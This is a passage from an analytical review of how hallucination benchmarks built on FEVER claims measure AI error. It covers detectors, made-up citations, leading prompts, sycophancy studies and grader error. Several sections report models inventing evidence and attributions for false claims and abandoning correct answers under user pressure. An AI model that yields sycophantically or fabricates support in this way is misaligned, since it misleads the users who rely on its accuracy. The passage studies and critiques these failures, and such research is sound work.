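Some detectors compare the claim with evidence. To test theirs, Wang and colleagues built ME-FEVER, a set of 3,901 FEVER claims, 1,238 of them for testing. Each claim comes with its original Wikipedia evidence and distracting paragraphs, most of them written by GPT-4-Turbo. Two of these paragraphs are about something else, four are about the same subject but don't help to check the claim, and up to three are deliberately misleading. HALU-J, a 7-billion-parameter model the researchers trained for this task, labelled 91% of the test claims correctly, compared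 with 83% for GPT-4o.

Kamelhar used FEVER to test GSAR, a method for checking reports by AI agents, with four recent models as judges. On a sample of 50 claims, GPT-5.4 marked 31% of the refuted claims as contradicted by the evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked 15%. On a sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7 marked 6%. The 31% and 15% would match 4 and 2 out of 13 refuted claims, so the models in the smaller sample could differ by just two claims.

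These models probably had the knowledge, since the much older GPT-4 scored 89.2% on FEVER from memory. The set-up is a more likely cause. The judges could also label a claim "complementary", meaning that it adds a compatible point of view, and Kamelhar reports that Opus tended to give ambiguous claims that label. The database that supplied the evidence also contained the claims themselves, so a search for text similar to a false claim could have returned that same claim as evidence.

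Other detectors judge the claim alone. Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026), in *The Energy of Falsehood*, trained a diffusion model on 20,000 SUPPORTED claims. A diffusion model learns to restore text that random noise has damaged. Their detector adds noise to a claim, has the model restore it, and uses a second model to estimate how likely the restored version is to contradict the original. They expected true claims to come back almost unchanged and false ones to move towards the truth. For example, a claim that the Roman Empire fell in 2020 might come back with the year 476.

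The detector was tested on 500 SUPPORTED and 500 REFUTED claims and scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The diffusion method alone reached 0.640, and combining it with a simple classifier gave 0.725. Under the bell-curve assumptions, 0.725 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.85, well below model A's.

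The simple classifier alone scored 0.710. It saw only the claim and the stock sentence "This is a true statement", so it had to rely on what it had learned in training and on cues in the wording. With 1,000 claims, each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the improvement from 0.710 to 0.725 may be due to chance. On claims from HoVer, which require several articles to check, the classifier's score fell to 0.525, hardly better than guessing. Gautam and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting to FEVER's simple sentences. If they are right, part of the classifier's score on FEVER came from how FEVER's claims are written.

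The classifier's accuracy on FEVER was 64.5%, close to ChatGPT 3.5's 65.89% in *Poly-FEVER*. The comparison is rough because the claims and their mix of labels may differ. Still, a small program given no evidence can apparently score in the mid-60s, so a score in that range doesn't reliably show that a model knows the facts.

Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used ordinary language models as detectors and improved the prompt by selecting its two worked examples. The researchers trained a small network on the model's internal representations of labelled items and picked the examples closest to a typical point the network had learned. Accuracy on FEVER ranged from 50.2% to 74.7% across six models. The main text doesn't give the number of test claims, and each figure comes from a single run.

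The choice of worked examples in the prompt made a large difference to accuracy. On the same claims, Falcon3-3B, a small model, scored 64.0% with one method of selecting the examples and 74.7% with the new one. A comparison of two models' scores on FEVER may therefore partly reflect which examples each researcher used.

### Errors by people and errors by models

A detector's score on FEVER matters for real hallucinations only if it detects models' errors about as well as annotators' errors. One way to examine this is to test the same detector on both. Bodla and colleagues also used HaluEval, in which ChatGPT wrote false answers, dialogue replies and summaries on request. The table gives the accuracy of each model with the new prompts:

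| Model | FEVER | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 74.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 57.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.1% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 56.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 69.6% | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 66.4% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 50.2% | 52.0% | 52.0% | not reported |

Falcon3-3B scored highest on FEVER but near chance on HaluEval's dialogue and question-answering tasks. Mistral-7B scored eight points lower than Falcon3-3B on FEVER but much higher on dialogue. With only six models, the overall relationship between FEVER and HaluEval scores is uncertain, but these results give no reason to choose a detector for dialogue by its FEVER score.

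Response bias may explain some of the weak HaluEval results. With one of the older methods of choosing examples, all six models scored exactly 50.0% on the questions. A model would get that score by giving the same verdict every time on a test with equal numbers of correct and false answers.

HALU-J shows a similar pattern. It labelled 90% of FEVER claims correctly when it had a single piece of evidence, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on 1,000 items from HaluEval (65% compared with 81%) and on 233 claims from FacTool, a project on checking the output of generative models (76% compared with 84%). Wang and colleagues had trained HALU-J on FEVER claims, which probably explains its advantage there.

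These comparisons don't isolate the effect of who wrote the errors. The detector must compare HaluEval's dialogue replies and summaries with a conversation or a document, which gives them a longer context than a FEVER claim. Also, ChatGPT wrote the errors in both HaluEval and FactCHD on request, not by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase FEVER-style claims, without changing their meaning, to make them more like a model's own output. They checked 100 of the rephrased claims in English and Chinese and found that none had changed from true to false or the reverse. When ChatGPT judged the rephrased claims, its accuracy fell from 65.89% to 61.88% in English but rose from 45.48% to 58.80% in Arabic. The rephrased false claims are in ChatGPT's wording but still contain the annotators' errors, so these results can't show whether ChatGPT would detect its own mistakes.

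A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to detect than FEVER's false claims. If a model writes that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998, it presumably assigned that year a high probability, and it uses the same parameters when it later judges the sentence. FEVER's annotators chose errors without regard to what a model would consider probable, and some of their claims are absurd. A model's FEVER score therefore probably overstates its ability to detect its own errors.

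The best argument for using FEVER anyway is that judging and writing draw on the same knowledge. Rejecting "1998" for the right reason takes some knowledge of when the band formed, which also helps a model write "1993". FACTOR's false sentences, like FEVER's, each alter a detail of a true sentence from Wikipedia, and models that scored one of them above the true sentence seldom wrote the fact correctly. A fixed list of claims also covers facts that a model would otherwise leave out. Muhlgay and colleagues point out that tests of free text over-represent the facts a model tends to mention and can miss rare ones.

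A bad score is much stronger evidence about how a model writes than a good one. A model with a low d′ on simple claims about famous people probably makes mistakes when it writes about those people. A model with a high d′ may still make frequent mistakes in its own writing, especially on obscure subjects that FEVER hardly covers.

A direct test would start with false statements that a model wrote while answering ordinary questions. For each one, a person would write the correct statement and another false one about the same fact, in the style of FEVER's annotators. The model would judge all three in separate conversations, and the researcher would compute d′ twice, first with the model's errors as the false claims and then with the person's. If the two values were similar, FEVER-style claims would be a fair substitute for that model's own errors. If d′ were much lower for the model's errors,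 the difference would show how much a FEVER score overstates the model's ability to catch them.

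## What does a model write after it is given a false claim?

A model writing its own text can repeat a false claim, correct it, add to it or change the subject. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found a way to score such text, using models that had not been trained for conversation and only continued the text they were given. FalseCite uses the same kind of FEVER claims but adds made-up citations and reports a single hallucination rate.

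### Continuing a true or false sentence

FactualityPrompts, a test by Lee and colleagues, uses 8,000 SUPPORTED claims as true openings and 8,000 REFUTED claims as false ones. According to an appendix, both sets came from FEVER's validation set. The researchers dropped claims that would make poor openings, such as those too short to give a model any context. The true and false openings are about the same length, averaging 9.77 and 9.48 tokens.

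There are more false openings than REFUTED claims in FEVER's validation set, which has only 6,666 even with the development and test portions merged. Repeated rows could explain the extra openings, as they could for FalseCite.

Software first discarded continuations that were unlikely to state facts, such as those with no named entity, a question mark or the word "I". It then compared the rest with the Wikipedia page that FEVER records for each claim. The first measure is named-entity error:

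NE_ER = |HALLU_NE| / |ALL_NE|

ALL_NE is the set of named entities in the model's text, and HALLU_NE contains the ones that do not appear on the page. A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The second measure is the entailment ratio:

Entail_R = |ENTAIL_gen| / |ALL_gen|

ALL_gen is the set of continuations, and ENTAIL_gen is the subset that a RoBERTa model trained for the task classifies as following from a relevant Wikipedia sentence. The measure is strict because ENTAIL_gen excludes continuations that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts.

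Two paid workers and one of the researchers checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia to test whether the measures agree with people. The researcher's judgements had a correlation of 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with named-entity error, so text with more errors tended to seem less factual. For the majority view of all three people, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46, which means the entailment ratio accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the majority's judgements. The researcher probably checked more carefully than the workers, but may also have shared the assumptions behind the measures.

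These are the results for the model with 530 billion parameters:

| How the software picked words | Opening | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top 90% of probability (nucleus sampling) | True | 33.30% | 11.80% |
| Random draw from the top 90% of probability (nucleus sampling) | False | 40.49% | 7.25% |
| Always the most likely word | True | 20.85% | 31.94% |
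| Always the most likely word | False | 27.95% | 19.91% |

With either method, a false opening raised named-entity error by about seven percentage points. Most of the error also occurred after true openings, which a test with only false openings could not have shown. Under nucleus sampling, the gap was only four points for the smallest model, which has 126 million parameters. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at imitating the truth or falsehood of an opening.

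Neither measure records whether the model accepted the claim. After the opening "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom", the 530-billion-parameter model credited the series to a Dutch company, Talpa. That name should not be on the show's page, so named-entity error goes up. After an opening that called Michael Jordan inactive in the 1980s and 90s, the same model wrote that the Chicago Bulls were inactive in those decades. That statement is just as wrong, but Jordan's page certainly mentions the Bulls, so the name counts as correct. Named-entity error also penalises a true detail that is missing from the page.

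### FalseCite's made-up citations

Mao and colleagues compared each model's responses to a false claim on its own and to the same claim attributed to a source. They list 29 sources, from the World Health Organization to PopCulture.com, and 12 phrases such as "According to" and "Researchers at", which gives 348 possible citations. The sources are real organisations and publications, and only their link to the claim is invented. Each citation comes before the claim and gives no title, author or date.

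In one version of the dataset, the researchers paired citations with claims at random. In the other, they used an encoder to give each claim the citation closest to it in meaning. They tested three models:

| Model | Citation | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | None | 62.45% | 34.03% | 3.52% |
| Falcon-7B | Random | 77.91% | 16.44% | 5.65% |
| Falcon-7B | Matched | 70.83% | 21.44% | 7.73% |
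| Mistral-7B | None | 34.56% | 59.36% | 6.08% |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 53.28% | 32.83% | 13.89% |
| Mistral-7B | Matched | 45.82% | 41.25% | 12.93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 23.97% | 76.03% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Random | 63.62% | 36.38% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Matched | 61.00% | 39.00% | 0.00% |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate without citations and by far the largest increase with them, about 40 percentage points for random citations and 37 for matched ones. The table contradicts the paper's introduction, which describes the effect as particularly pronounced in smaller models. Falcon-7B's rate had less room to rise because most of its responses already counted as hallucinations, but GPT-4o-mini changed most even after allowing for this. Its increase with random citations equals 52% of the responses that had not counted as hallucinations without citations, compared with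 41% for Falcon-7B and 29% for Mistral-7B.

Mao and colleagues also recorded hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it writes, and grouped similar ones into clusters. When plotted, the hidden states formed a horn shape whether or not the response was hallucinated. Two clusters had slightly higher hallucination rates, but there was no other obvious pattern.

### Why did random citations have more effect?

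Random citations raised the rate more than matched ones in every model. The difference was about 7 points for Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B but under 3 for GPT-4o-mini. Mao and colleagues conclude from this that plausible citations work better on stronger models, which can distinguish citations that are likely to be real from those that aren't. If that were right, matched citations should have misled GPT-4o-mini more than random ones, but they misled it slightly less.

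Poor matching may be one reason. The matched version of "Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team" attributes the claim to the Wall Street Journal, and so do what seem to be the matched versions of the claims about Darth Vader and Barack Obama. For the question about water falling from the sky, the matched source seems to be the WHO and the random one Science Magazine, even though Science Magazine fits better. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that "matched" citations were often no more convincing than random ones.

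The grader may also have favoured matched citations. Mao and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to judge the claim when it could not verify a citation, but they report that the grader still marks a response as hallucinated if the source is completely implausible. Random pairing produces more implausible sources, so it could raise the reported hallucination rate even if the models accepted the same number of claims.

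### Different responses under one label

A prompt with a citation contains two false statements, one about the world and one about what a source reported. A model can accept or reject each separately, as these responses to two FalseCite claims show. Falcon-7B wrote the responses about Led Zeppelin, and GPT-4o-mini wrote those about rain.

| Claim | Source in the prompt | Response, in brief | Accepts the claim? | Goes along with the citation? |
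|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team | None | It was an English rock band. | No | – |
| Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team | WHO | According to the WHO, it was a rock band. | No | Yes, but changes its content |
| Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team | Wall Street Journal | It was a rock band, but the Journal reported that it began as a baseball team, the New Yardbirds. | Partly | Yes, and adds to it |
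| Water falling from the sky is "erosion" | None | The correct term is precipitation. | No | – |
| Water falling from the sky is "erosion" | Science Magazine | Researchers cited there call it erosion, and their evidence shows how rain wears away rock. | Yes | Yes, and adds to it |
| Water falling from the sky is "erosion" | WHO | Someone has misinterpreted the WHO's data, and the correct term is precipitation. | No | Yes, treats the data as real |

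A single hallucination rate can combine at least four behaviours. A model may repeat the claim as fact. It may report the claim as attributed to a source, as GPT-4o-mini did when it wrote that, according to the Wall Street Journal, a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader. It may invent support for the claim, as in the response that named the baseball team "The New Yardbirds", which was really an early name of Led Zeppelin. Or it may correct the claim but invent an attribution for the correction, as in the WHO response about Led Zeppelin.

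Mao and colleagues seem inconsistent about responses that correct a false claim but include an invented attribution. They count only the Wall Street Journal response about Led Zeppelin as a hallucination, not the one with the invented WHO statement. But they present the rain responses as hallucinations because of their fabricated attributions, while noting that the correction about precipitation is valid. If GPT-4.1 marked many such responses as hallucinations, part of GPT-4o-mini's increase came from answers that got the fact right.

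Reporting is also hard to classify. People often write "according to" to avoid vouching for a statement. But in the Darth Vader response, GPT-4o-mini followed the attribution with a sentence that praised the "international contributions" behind the character, which treated the claim as true. A grader who sees only the first sentence could reasonably choose either label.

It would be clearer to mark separately whether each response accepts the claim, treats the citation as real, and adds new false details. Only the first mark would count toward the acceptance rate. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a false statement about the source makes the whole response a hallucination, so researchers who use it should expect citations to raise the hallucination rate almost automatically.

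### What happens when true claims have citations too?

FalseCite lacks three controls that would help to explain its results:

- True claims with the same citations would show whether a citation makes a model accept falsehoods or makes it worse on all claims.
- A neutral opening with no source, such as "Here is a sentence", would show whether any extra words have the same effect.
- An explicit request to check the claim would show whether the model knows the fact but takes its task to be something else, such as continuing a news report.

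*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) provides the first of these controls. Its test, AuthorityBench, has 110,282 claims from FEVER, SciQ and two sets of legal and medical questions. Half of the claims are true, and every claim appears with a real citation, with a made-up one and with none. The citations give an author, a publication and a year, so they look more like academic references than FalseCite's do.

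The table shows the share of responses that counted as hallucinations, with true and false claims kept apart:

| Model | False claims, no citation | Effect of made-up citation on false claims | True claims, no citation | True claims, made-up citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.89% | Fell by 13.85 points | 20.83% | 43.76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.00% | Fell by 6.52 points | 32.13% | 47.11% |
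| GPT 5.4 mini | 21.01% | Fell | 17.63% | 37.27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.40% | No clear change | 13.04% | 16.28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.21% | Rose | 12.53% | 22.73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.24% | Rose | 20.00% | 24.14% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 21.51% | Rose | 35.89% | 40.63% |

Citations raised the rate on false claims by at most 4.57 points here, whereas in FalseCite they raised it in every model, by 8 to 40 points. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, citations and graders. But citations evidently do not always cause a large increase on false claims. Here, only the rate on true claims rose in every model, an effect FalseCite could not have detected.

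We can estimate the signal detection measures for Claude Haiku 4.5 if we assume that every error on a false claim means accepting it and every error on a true claim means rejecting it. Without citations, d′ is about 1.4 and c about −0.2. With made-up citations, d′ is about 1.3 and c about −0.6, if the fall of 6.52 points is measured from the 17.00% in the table. On these assumptions, the citations barely changed the model's ability to tell true from false but made it more inclined to reject all claims. This would have looked like an improvement on a test set with only false claims. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, so they did get worse at telling true from false.

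Made-up citations raised the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 77% on true general-knowledge claims, which all come from FEVER. Khurana and colleagues interpret errors on true claims as denials of correct facts, but neither model seems likely to deny three quarters of a set of simple facts about well-known subjects. The grader may also have counted responses as hallucinations when they questioned the made-up reference but not the fact, and its yes-or-no label does not distinguish these responses from denials of the fact.

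Khurana and colleagues also varied the made-up citations, and found that the prestige of the publication made no consistent difference. In most combinations of model and subject, citations from a different field caused more errors than citations from the claim's own field, although Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such difference. This fits FalseCite's finding that random citations had a larger effect than matched ones, and is further evidence against the idea that plausible sources are the most misleading.

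The position of the citation mattered more. Results differed by 4 to 17 points between formats, depending on the model. Opening with "According to [source]" was the worst or second-worst format for five of the seven models. FalseCite always names the source first, so its results may overstate the effect of citations in other positions.

### From a neutral question to a demand for agreement

A prompt can suggest that a claim is true without naming a source. In *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025) precede questions about common misconceptions with a wrong answer introduced by "It is said that". One such answer is that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. Comparing this opening with "The Wall Street Journal reports that" would show how much of a citation's effect comes from the source.

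Shangguan and colleagues also have the model rewrite the leading prompt in neutral terms, and use both versions to choose each word of the answer:

p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | neutral) − α × logit(y | leading)]

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word y, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a word scores higher after the leading prompt than after the neutral one, the subtraction makes it less likely, and a larger α strengthens the correction. The method is meant to reduce errors, but the difference between the two logits could also measure how far a false statement moves the model towards a wrong answer, even when the final answer stays correct.

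Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested the effect of wording in much more detail. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five prompts. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. In the mildest prompt, the user asks the model to verify the claim. In the second, the user mentions having heard it, and in the third, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence. The fourth is a request for an article confirming the claim, and the fifth is a demand for a report confirming it.

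The table shows how often four of the models correctly disagreed with a false claim. All four were set to write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

| Model | Asks to verify | Mentions the claim | Asks for evidence | Requests an article | Demands a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
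| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 16% or 41% on the same claims, depending only on what the user asked for. The four models' error rates were within about five points of one another when the user asked them to verify the claims, but about 34 points apart when the user told them to write a report. A ranking of models based on one wording of the request may not hold for another.

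As the prompts became more insistent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on true claims rose from 80.3% to 91.4%. Its d′ fell only from about 1.8 to 1.6, while c rose from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the model mainly became more likely to agree. GPT-OSS 20B also agreed with true claims more often, but its d′ fell from about 1.15 to 0.35, so it lost most of its ability to tell true claims from false ones. The d′ and c values are rough because a response that took no position counted as an error on both kinds of claim.

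Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. In 43% of them, the model had left out contrary evidence, selected only favourable evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained wholly invented evidence, almost always after a request for an article or a report. Invented support may therefore depend as much on the task as on the claim, because a model that has to write a report confirming something false has no real evidence to use.

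Small models may not check a claim well even when asked to. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rest on a false assumption. The researchers asked five small models directly whether each question's assumptions were sound. Four scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the fifth scored 0.43 because it approved nearly every question. The false assumptions in ordinary questions are often implicit, so they are probably harder to find than the errors in FEVER's short claims.

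### Pressure after a correct answer

FalseCite gives the model the false claim at the start. If the model accepts the claim, the researcher can't tell whether it didn't know the fact or knew it and went along with the prompt. Researchers call going along with a user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy, and those who study it often have the model answer first.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions with 1.2 million trials, tests models in two ways. In some trials, the user's first message contains a false claim. In others, the model first answers the question without seeing the claim, and the user then objects. The researchers keep only those trials in which the first answer is correct, so a model that changes its answer was able to give the right one. The same procedure would work for FalseCite. Researchers would ask models when the Backstreet Boys formed, keep those that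 answer 1993, and only then present the citation for 1998.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, and challenged the models' answers. It reports sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. This figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which made up 43.52% of all cases, leaving about 15% in which a model gave up a correct answer.

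The challenges had four levels, which *FIGS* (2026), a later study of sycophancy, describes in order of strength. The user first contradicts the answer, then claims expertise, then gives a justification and finally adds a made-up citation. Fanous and colleagues found that challenges with citations were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, while simple contradictions were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. But each level includes everything from the levels before it, so the result does not separate the effect of the citation from the effects of the claimed expertise and the justification.

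*FIGS* criticises *SycEval* for counting a justified correction and a surrender to pressure as the same thing. *SycEval*'s design partly justifies counting them together. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a version of the procedure in which another model writes the challenge and invents the supporting evidence, even when the challenge points to the right answer. A model may therefore switch to the right answer for a bad reason. Still, the user ends up with correct information, and a hallucination test would record no error.

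Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came in a follow-up message than when they judged both arguments side by side. FalseCite presents each claim in a single message, with no earlier answer for the model to defend, so its rates can't be compared directly with those from tests in which a user objects.

### When the model has nothing else to go on

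In all these tests, a model may know the relevant fact from its training. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, removed that possibility by having Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than those in FalseCite, look up the colour code of an invented item. The conversation contained a false code, and the model could answer with a code or abstain if it had too little information.

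Whether the model adopted the false code depended heavily on where the code appeared. In the first experiment, the model never adopted the code from an earlier assistant message, but it adopted the code from a record returned by a software tool in 14 of 24 trials. Marking the record as "unchecked" didn't help, since the model still adopted the code in 15 of 24 trials. When Bronder repeated the tool version four days later, the count fell to 7 of 24, so the exact rates are unstable.

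In a later experiment, the user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in all 60 trials where it appeared as ordinary text and in 57 of 60 where it came from the tool. Plain text was as effective as tool output once the user had presented it as part of the task. FalseCite's citations could work similarly, by making the claim look like material to use rather than a statement to check.

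These results come from one model on one artificial task, and following the only available record is more reasonable than agreeing that Led Zeppelin played baseball. In a separate run with somewhat different instructions, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking the code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes.

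## How far does grading error change the reported rate?

Software can grade a verdict by comparing it with the dataset's label, but a free response needs a grader to read it and decide whether it contains a hallucination. When there are thousands of responses, the grader is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the reported rate.

Simpler software grades responses badly. ROUGE, a common automatic score, measures how many words a response shares with a reference answer. "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998" differs from the correct sentence in only one word of six, so it would score well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that ROUGE missed many of the hallucinations that human judges identified, while a language-model grader agreed much more closely with the human labels.

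### FalseCite's grader

Mao and colleagues would have preferred human annotators or a grader that could look things up, but they lacked the time and access. They defend using GPT-4.1 as the grader by citing its 75.2% accuracy on HaluEval. Grading FalseCite is a different task because its responses react to a false claim and may combine a correct fact with an invented attribution. They report no comparison between GPT-4.1's labels and human labels on FalseCite's responses.

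In one clear grading mistake, GPT-4.1 marked a false claim by Mistral-7B as not hallucinated. Mistral-7B had written that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the Golden State Warriors basketball team plays only in California. FalseCite treats this claim as false, and it is false as worded because the team plays away games in other states. GPT-4.1 called it factually correct because the team's home games are in California. Mao and colleagues blame the plausible citation, but GPT-4.1's explanation doesn't mention the Journal, and a generous reading of "only" would explain the mistake just as well.

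GPT-4.1 marked a response "unsure" when it could not verify the facts. It did so for up to 8% of Falcon-7B's responses and 14% of Mistral-7B's, but for none of GPT-4o-mini's in any of the three conditions, which is odd. GPT-4o-mini may have written more clearly, or the grading prompt could have been different.

How "unsure" responses are counted matters most for Mistral-7B. Its hallucination rate rises by 18.7 percentage points with random citations if they count as not hallucinated, as in Mao and colleagues' figures. If they are left out, the rise is about 25 points. If each could be either hallucinated or not, the rise could be anywhere from 13 to 33 points.

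### Accuracy depends on the task

A single accuracy figure can hide a useless grader. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, describes an automatic detector with an accuracy of 86% to 90% that labelled every response as free of hallucination. It was usually right only because most responses contained none. Two separate figures reveal the problem:

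- Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated responses that the grader marks as hallucinated.
- Specificity is the share of other responses that the grader marks as not hallucinated.

The detector had 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity. GPT graders in the same study had 9.3% sensitivity on one set of responses and 1.6% on another.

Graders do far better on some other tasks. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), models answered questions about invented people, such as what Busu Bobaka does for a living. The grader only had to decide whether the model had refused or made something up, and it matched human labels on all 200 examples. Agreement was 85.8% in another part of the study.

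At the other extreme, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested graders on summaries that popular detectors had disagreed about. GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity averaged 56.29%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because these summaries were chosen to be hard, the figure understates how well GPT-4o grades ordinary ones. FalseCite's responses probably fall between these extremes in difficulty, since the facts are simple but the attributions are hard to classify.

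### Correcting the rate

If researchers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the reported rate. The grader marks a response as hallucinated either because it is, or by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The correction works only if the grader does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

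As an illustration, suppose that GPT-4.1's sensitivity and specificity on FalseCite were both 75.2%. For GPT-4o-mini without citations, the correction gives (0.2397 + 0.752 − 1) / (0.752 + 0.752 − 1), or about −2%. The table compares this assumption with a more accurate grader, counting "unsure" as not hallucinated:

| Model and citation | Reported rate | Corrected, if both are 75.2% | Corrected, if both are 90% |
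|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 23.97% | −2% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini, random | 63.62% | 77% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 34.56% | 19% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 53.28% | 57% | 54% |
| Falcon-7B, none | 62.45% | 75% | 66% |
| Falcon-7B, random | 77.91% | 105% | 85% |

Hallucination rates of −2% and 105% are impossible, so the assumed error rates don't fit the data, and we can't infer the true rates from them. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 75.2% would mark 24.8% of responses as hallucinated if none were, and 75.2% if all were. GPT-4.1's reported rates fall outside this range, one below it and one above.

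An accuracy of 75.2% could also come from unequal sensitivity and specificity, such as 60.4% and 90%. If half of HaluEval's test items were true and half false, the two must average 75.2%. If GPT-4.1's error rates also stayed the same across models and conditions, no two observed rates could differ by more than 50.4 points, but the highest and lowest rates in FalseCite differ by 53.9. Chance could explain the extra 3.5 points only if FalseCite used roughly a thousand responses or fewer in each condition. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 was more accurate on FalseCite than on HaluEval, or its error rates varied between models or conditions.

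In the table, the correction makes low rates lower and high rates higher. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, grading error pulls every observed rate towards 50%. When they differ, it pulls observed rates towards a different value. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a grader approves 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

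### When does a difference survive grading error?

FalseCite's main result is a difference between conditions, which can be more robust than the rates themselves. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without citations, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. A grader with constant error rates therefore shrinks a real difference but can't create one. If sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, GPT-4o-mini's reported increase of about 40 points with random citations would correspond to a true increase of about 50.

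If citations change the grader's error rates, the reported rates for cited and uncited claims can differ even when the model's true rates don't. Suppose the grader, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes on responses to uncited claims, and citations had no effect on GPT-4o-mini. To produce the reported rate of 63.62%, the grader would have to mark 52% of the acceptable responses to cited claims as unacceptable. That seems too many to come from factual mistakes alone, but it is more plausible if the grader also rejected factually correct responses for invented attributions, as it may have done. GPT-4o-mini's rate of accepting false claims probably rose with citations, but the reported figures don't show by how much.

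Grading error could much more easily explain the gap between random and matched citations. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap is 2.6 points. The grader could produce a gap of that size by marking as unacceptable an extra 7% of the acceptable responses to randomly cited claims, whose sources are more often implausible.

Evidence is mixed on whether source labels sway graders in general. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which graders chose between two responses labelled by source. They favoured responses labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and preferred both to responses labelled as coming from an unknown source. Their explanations never mentioned the labels. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that adding references to answers did not raise the scores given by GPT-4o-mini, which often called the references unnecessary. Both studies concern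 answer quality, so neither shows how a citation affects GPT-4.1 when it looks for hallucinations.

The grader's error rates can also vary with the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from an exam-style test. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The table above carries the same risk because it applies one pair of error rates to Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini.

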